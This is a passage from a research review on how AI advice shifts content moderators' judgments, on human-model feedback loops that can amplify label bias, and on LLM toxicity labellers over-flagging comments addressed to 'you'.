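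The advantage of scepticism also depends on how accurate the AI is. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. With four errors in seven, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the sceptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%. A platform that chose sceptical moderators to guard against AI errors could therefore make more mistakes overall.

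Whether the AI's figures in the first three tables were all right or all wrong did not noticeably affect how people treated the later ones. Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10% also had no meaningful effect on accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was too small or the task too hard for extra effort to help. People caught 82% of simple number errors, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the definitions in the instructions to recognise. Moderators face a similar difficulty when they check an AI's reading of a platform rule.

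The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether people would have done better alone. It also did not vary any irrelevant cue.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer might be less easily swayed by advice after committing to a verdict. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people each label three short news items as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, a task close to moderation. Participants labelled each item alone, then saw a label and an explanation from GPT-4o and answered again.

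Participants in the news experiment kept 321 of their 372 original answers (86%). Of the 144 answers that differed from the AI's, they changed 42 (29%) to match it. This is far less than the weight of about 0.8 in the hiring experiment, but the difference does not show that judging first reduces the AI's influence, because the tasks had little in common and everyone in the news experiment judged first. A proper test would randomly assign half of the participants to see the advice immediately.

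Participants were no more likely to change their judgments when doing so brought them closer to the reference labels, which were based on the political leaning of each item's publisher. Their agreement with the reference label rose from 68% to 76% when the AI matched it and fell from 26% to 18% when the AI did not. The AI matched about half of the labels, so the gains and losses cancelled out and overall agreement stayed at 47%. Participants' confidence also rose by about the same amount whether or not the AI matched the label.

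Even if judging first reduces the weight reviewers give to advice, it will not always reduce bias. In the example at the start of this section, suppose it halves the weight from 0.4 to 0.2. With advice that responds strongly to the quoted rule, the assisted cue effect falls from 0.62 to 0.56. With cue-blind advice, the effect rises from 0.30 to 0.40, because reviewers keep more of their own bias.

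### Reasons instead of verdicts

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the explanation, showing half of the participants one sentence and the other half three points. Those who saw three points changed 37 of 186 answers, compared with 14 of 186 for those who saw one sentence. Their odds of changing an answer were about three times as high (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.9).

So longer reasons seem to give advice more weight, whether or not the advice is right. The researchers generated the two versions separately, and for 8 of the 60 news items the versions also had different labels. Leaving out those items hardly changed the result. But every explanation came with a label, so the experiment compares more reasons with fewer and does not test giving reasons instead of a label.

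Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *COMPLLLM*. They asked 232 people to judge whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. Every participant saw an existing label from one demographic group of human annotators, and for some conversations participants also received help from an AI. The researchers then compared participants' answers with the majority vote of a larger pool of annotators.

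| Help in addition to the existing label | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A bare AI verdict | 48.2% |
| General features of the conversation | 48.0% |
| Hints about what the existing label may have missed | 60.9% |

The successful hints came from a language model that the researchers had trained to find information the existing label did not reflect. Each hint named a feature, such as "promotes violence", and gave a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. The general features, which could include uninformative ones such as a mention of a public figure, did not help. Advice that offers information instead of a verdict therefore helps only if the information is relevant and new to the reviewer.

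The bare verdict had almost no effect on accuracy, although it came from a model that predicted the majority vote well in other tests. People apparently gave it little weight, unlike the recommendations in the hiring experiment. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the existing label matched the majority vote 85% of the time in the researchers' test data, so people who simply copied it should have scored far above 50% on similar conversations.

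The experiment measured accuracy, not directional bias. A hint that points to the part of a post that matters under the rule may draw the reviewer's attention away from an irrelevant cue. But if a quoted rule also biases the model, the model could present the quoted rule as its hint. Testing this would require hints based on both the original and altered versions of the same case.

Advice can also be a counterargument to the reviewer's view instead of support for a verdict. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write notes adding context to political posts, like the Community Notes on X. The writers then revised their notes after receiving GPT-4 feedback that either argued against the note, supported it or neutrally restated it. Another 1,354 people rated the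 helpfulness of the original and revised notes.

Writers' final notes were less similar to the feedback when it was argumentative. Among notes that did resemble the feedback, those that had received arguments or support were more likely to improve than those that had received a restatement. The estimated benefit was largest for arguments, whether Democrats or Republicans judged the notes, though when Democrats judged them, the benefit of support was almost the same. Telling writers that the feedback came from a human expert instead of an AI did not significantly change how closely they followed it.

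The researchers measure how much writers used the feedback by how similar their final notes are to it. This measure is imperfect because a neutral restatement resembles the original note, so a writer who ignores it and changes nothing will still get a high score. Similarity to a counterargument is better evidence that the writer engaged with it. The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but writers chose how much of it to use, and those who used more may have been more careful in general. The results suggest that counterarguments can help people who take them seriously, but they do not show that giving counterarguments to every writer would produce better notes on average.

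Approval from both parties suggests that a note is not blatantly one-sided, but the study did not check whether the notes were accurate. A moderation experiment could adapt the method by having an AI challenge each reviewer's first verdict, whichever side the reviewer took. If the reviewer had sided with the merchant because of a quoted rule, the challenge might expose the weak reason. It might also lead the reviewer to abandon a sound verdict, so researchers would have to measure both the cue effect and the response to real evidence.

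## What happens when people and models learn from each other

A platform can train its next model on its reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers saw AI suggestions, the new model learns partly from an older model's output. This creates a loop when reviewers see the new model's suggestions and their decisions become training labels again.

### When a loop makes a bias grow

The weighting formula for advice can be extended to this loop. Let *h* be the cue effect for people working alone, *w* the weight they give to advice and *b*ₙ the cue effect in the labels after *n* rounds. Suppose training multiplies the bias in the labels by a gain *g*, so that the model's cue effect is *g* × *b*ₙ. Then the cue effect in the next set of labels is

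*b*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *g* × *b*ₙ

In the invented example below, an irrelevant rule adds 10 points to unassisted reviewers' support for the merchant, and *w* is 0.4.

| Gain in training | First labels | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 17.2 | 19.8 | 30 |
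| 3 | 10 | 18 | 27.6 | 39.1 | Grows to the end of the scale |

The bias grows only if the gain is above 1. Even then, it settles at a fixed level if *w* × *g* is below 1, because reviewers' own judgments limit how far the labels can shift. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommender's decisions made the outcomes it later learned from more extreme. An initially unbiased model therefore drifted away from the truth, but its error also stopped growing after about 10,000 steps.

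There is good evidence that people's labels move toward a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main dataset, people who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87%. One label, for basing vaccination decisions on data, applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them.

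Testing a model against labels from people who have seen its suggestions can also make it look better than it is. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's average F1 score, which measures agreement with reference labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. The researchers did not train a new model on those labels. A platform could avoid both problems by having people judge some cases without AI and using only those cases for training and testing.

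### A network that learned from people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one turn of such a loop as part of a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. The researchers had made the faces by blending happy and sad photographs, so they knew the right answers, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad than happy.

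People called 53.1% of the arrays "more sad", although only half were. This small bias faded with practice, from 56.7% in the first block of trials to 51.9% in the rest. The researchers then trained an image-classifying neural network on all 5,000 answers. It classified 65.3% of 300 new arrays as "more sad", although again only half were. The bias had grown about fivefold, from 3 percentage points in people's answers to 15 in the network's.

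Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias in the answers participants gave before seeing the network's. On average, 56.3% of these were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Participants had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new arrays, which is different from relying on advice in a single case.

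By the end, these participants were more biased than the people who had trained the network. They had no bias on average just before they used the network, so the bias was new to them, although Glickman and Sharot call the effect amplification. The bias was also a general tendency to choose one answer, which is closer to a shifted threshold than to the effect of a cue.

### Why noisy labels amplified the bias

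Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network's bias had grown because people's answers were inconsistent. To test this, they trained the network on four sets of labels. In the table, bias is how far the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%, in percentage points.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
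| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same 3-point bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct and grew to 50 points when they were random. This happens because the network gives one answer per array and learns to choose whichever label is more likely. When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, and "more sad" is the more likely label for every array. Always answering "more sad" is then right 53% of the time, whereas answering it at random in 53% of cases would be right only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time.

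People's answers were between these extremes. If both sadness and people's errors follow normal distributions, even a program that measured sadness perfectly would learn a bias of about 8 points from labels with this accuracy and bias. The rest of the 15 points may arise because the network read the faces poorly, which would make more arrays seem ambiguous.

Noisy labels could amplify a cue effect in moderation in the same way. Suppose reviewers side with the merchant in 48% of one kind of dispute, and in 52% when the merchant quotes an irrelevant rule. A model that always predicts the more likely verdict would side with the merchant in none of the original disputes and all of the altered ones. A model that accurately reported the probabilities would keep the difference at 4 points.

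The gain may fall in later rounds. People agree more when they see the same suggestions. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A model trained on more consistent labels has less noise to turn into bias, although it may still learn the bias those labels already contain.

### Separating the AI's output from belief in AI

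Participants might have learned the bias because of what the network answered or because they believed an AI was answering. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot told some people that the network's answers came from a person and told others that a person's answers came from an AI. The human answers came from 50 people who had seen a sample of the first group's answers and then judged ten arrays each, calling 54.8% of the arrays "more sad". Each row of the table describes a different group of 50.

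| Real source | Label | Switched when the advice disagreed | Rise in bias from baseline | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points | 61.4% |
| Network | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points | 54.6% |
| People | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) | Not reported |

The label affected whether people accepted advice more than the advice's actual source did. Calling the adviser an AI raised the rate of switching by 18 points, averaged over both sources, while using the network's real output raised it by 3.

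The network's output contributed at least as much as the AI label to the bias that people learned. The output added about 3.5 points on average, a significant overall effect (p = 0.002). The label added about 2 points, which was not significant overall, but it made the bias grow faster over time (p = 0.026). If moderators aren't told that advice comes from an AI, they might therefore follow it less often but still learn its bias.

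The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, and the researchers also expected them to be more consistent. The comparison cannot separate these two differences, so human advisers as biased and consistent as the network might have had the same effect.

### Accurate advice and generated images

People can also learn from an AI to be more accurate. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors about as large as the biased algorithm's. Participants again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

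With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their lean to the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they picked up about 8% of its bias. Both effects were larger when new participants worked with only one algorithm for five blocks. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers found no difference in the relative size of the two effects.

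An algorithm that is always right gives people the correct answer after every trial. No moderation model is that accurate, and in many disputes nobody knows the right verdict. The result shows that learning from AI can help people, but not how accurate the AI has to be.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When it was asked for financial managers, 85% of its images showed white men. Fifty people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after seeing these images, and the share of their choices that were white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among 50 people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers compared the two changes directly and found a significant difference (p = 0.02). The Dianping experiment lacked this kind of test. The researchers do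 not know how long the Stable Diffusion effect lasts.

### How far the results apply to moderation

Judging a face array in half a second is very different from moderating a post, where the moderator can reread the text and check the rule. The network was also a small image classifier trained only for this task, so a language model's gain on moderators' labels could be much lower or higher than five. Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on the new participants' answers, so their "snowball effect" is a prediction about later rounds.

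Other researchers have found related effects but do not seem to have repeated the face experiment. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, biased recommendations strengthened or reversed gender stereotypes in people's choices, depending on which way the recommendations were biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute in which people worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis task. They kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it, although people could do the task well without help. The newer article reports that warning people about AI errors reduces this kind of learning.

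Mixing people and AI doesn't always make judgments more extreme. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that opinions were less polarised in mixed networks. It also cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups better balanced diversity and creativity.

### How machine labels can change the picture of online conversations

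A biased labeller can also mislead people about where moderation is needed. Much research on toxic comments has relied on Google's Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to replace it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared these models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments.

Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the difference came from the word "you" and its variants. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without such a word and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Deep replies address another person more often, so Haiku flagged more of them by mistake.

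To test whether the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance changed it to "they" in a sample of the comments. This removed two thirds of the false rise. Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels deep, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other such replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. This is strong evidence that the word works as a cue, although no people rated the edited comments and some edits may have changed more than the form of address.

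Three obvious remedies each increased the false rise: telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, letting it reason for longer, and showing it the comment being answered. When Haiku instead rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the human raters did, about a third of the distortion remained. All seven language models in the study flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" too often, but one, Gemma 3, showed no significant false rise with depth.

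Measuring overall agreement with human labels would not reveal such an error. Yue and Vance calculated that a model with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, which is very high, could still produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The estimate depends on whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in certain parts of a conversation. They developed a method for choosing which comments people should label, and about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result.

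The study did not retrain any model, but it shows how an error could enter a feedback loop. A platform that trusted Haiku's labels might send more deep replies to reviewers and show them the same labels as advice. If reviewers often agreed, their decisions would seem to confirm that deep replies are more toxic, and the next model trained on those decisions would learn the same error.

### Do biases compound across model generations?

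In a July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that a feedback loop makes each new generation of language models more biased. They write that biased models influence people's decisions, and the results flow back into the text and feedback used to train later models.

The paper cites a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues that strongly supports the claim that biased advice changes people's decisions. But it cites no study that measures the effect of training a new model on those decisions. Its main evidence that bias compounds is that newer or larger models are often more biased, which could have other causes.

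One study they cite, *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared Llama models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. As size and training data increased, the models agreed less often with openly stated stereotypes but made more stereotyped associations in an indirect test, such as matching White names with "good" and Black names with "bad". Larger models may simply learn the associations in human writing more thoroughly, without any feedback from earlier models.

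The two tests also differ in format. The direct test offered a neutral answer, which counted as unbiased, while the indirect test asked the model to choose a name for each word. A model choosing at random from the five White and five Black names would be scored as stereotyped 28% of the time. The opposite trends are informative, but the scores are not on a common scale.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite the face experiments, in which three newer models usually showed more bias than GPT-4o. The three come from different companies, and only GPT-5 is a successor to GPT-4o. Before seeing the results, Lehr and colleagues suggested that advanced models might learn human biases more precisely, which also would not require a feedback loop between people and models.

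Some biases shrink instead of growing. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the order of answers and claims about majority opinion influenced language models from 2026 much less than they influenced GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some implicit biases. Reasoning evidently does not remove all of them, since the three newer models in the face experiments were reasoning models and still showed bias.

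Compounding is therefore possible but unproven. A direct test would start with one model and train two lines of successors, one on decisions people made with the previous model's advice and the other on decisions people made alone. Researchers would test every generation on the same original and altered cases. If the loop compounds a bias, the cue effect should grow with each generation in the line with AI advice, and grow less or not at all in the other.
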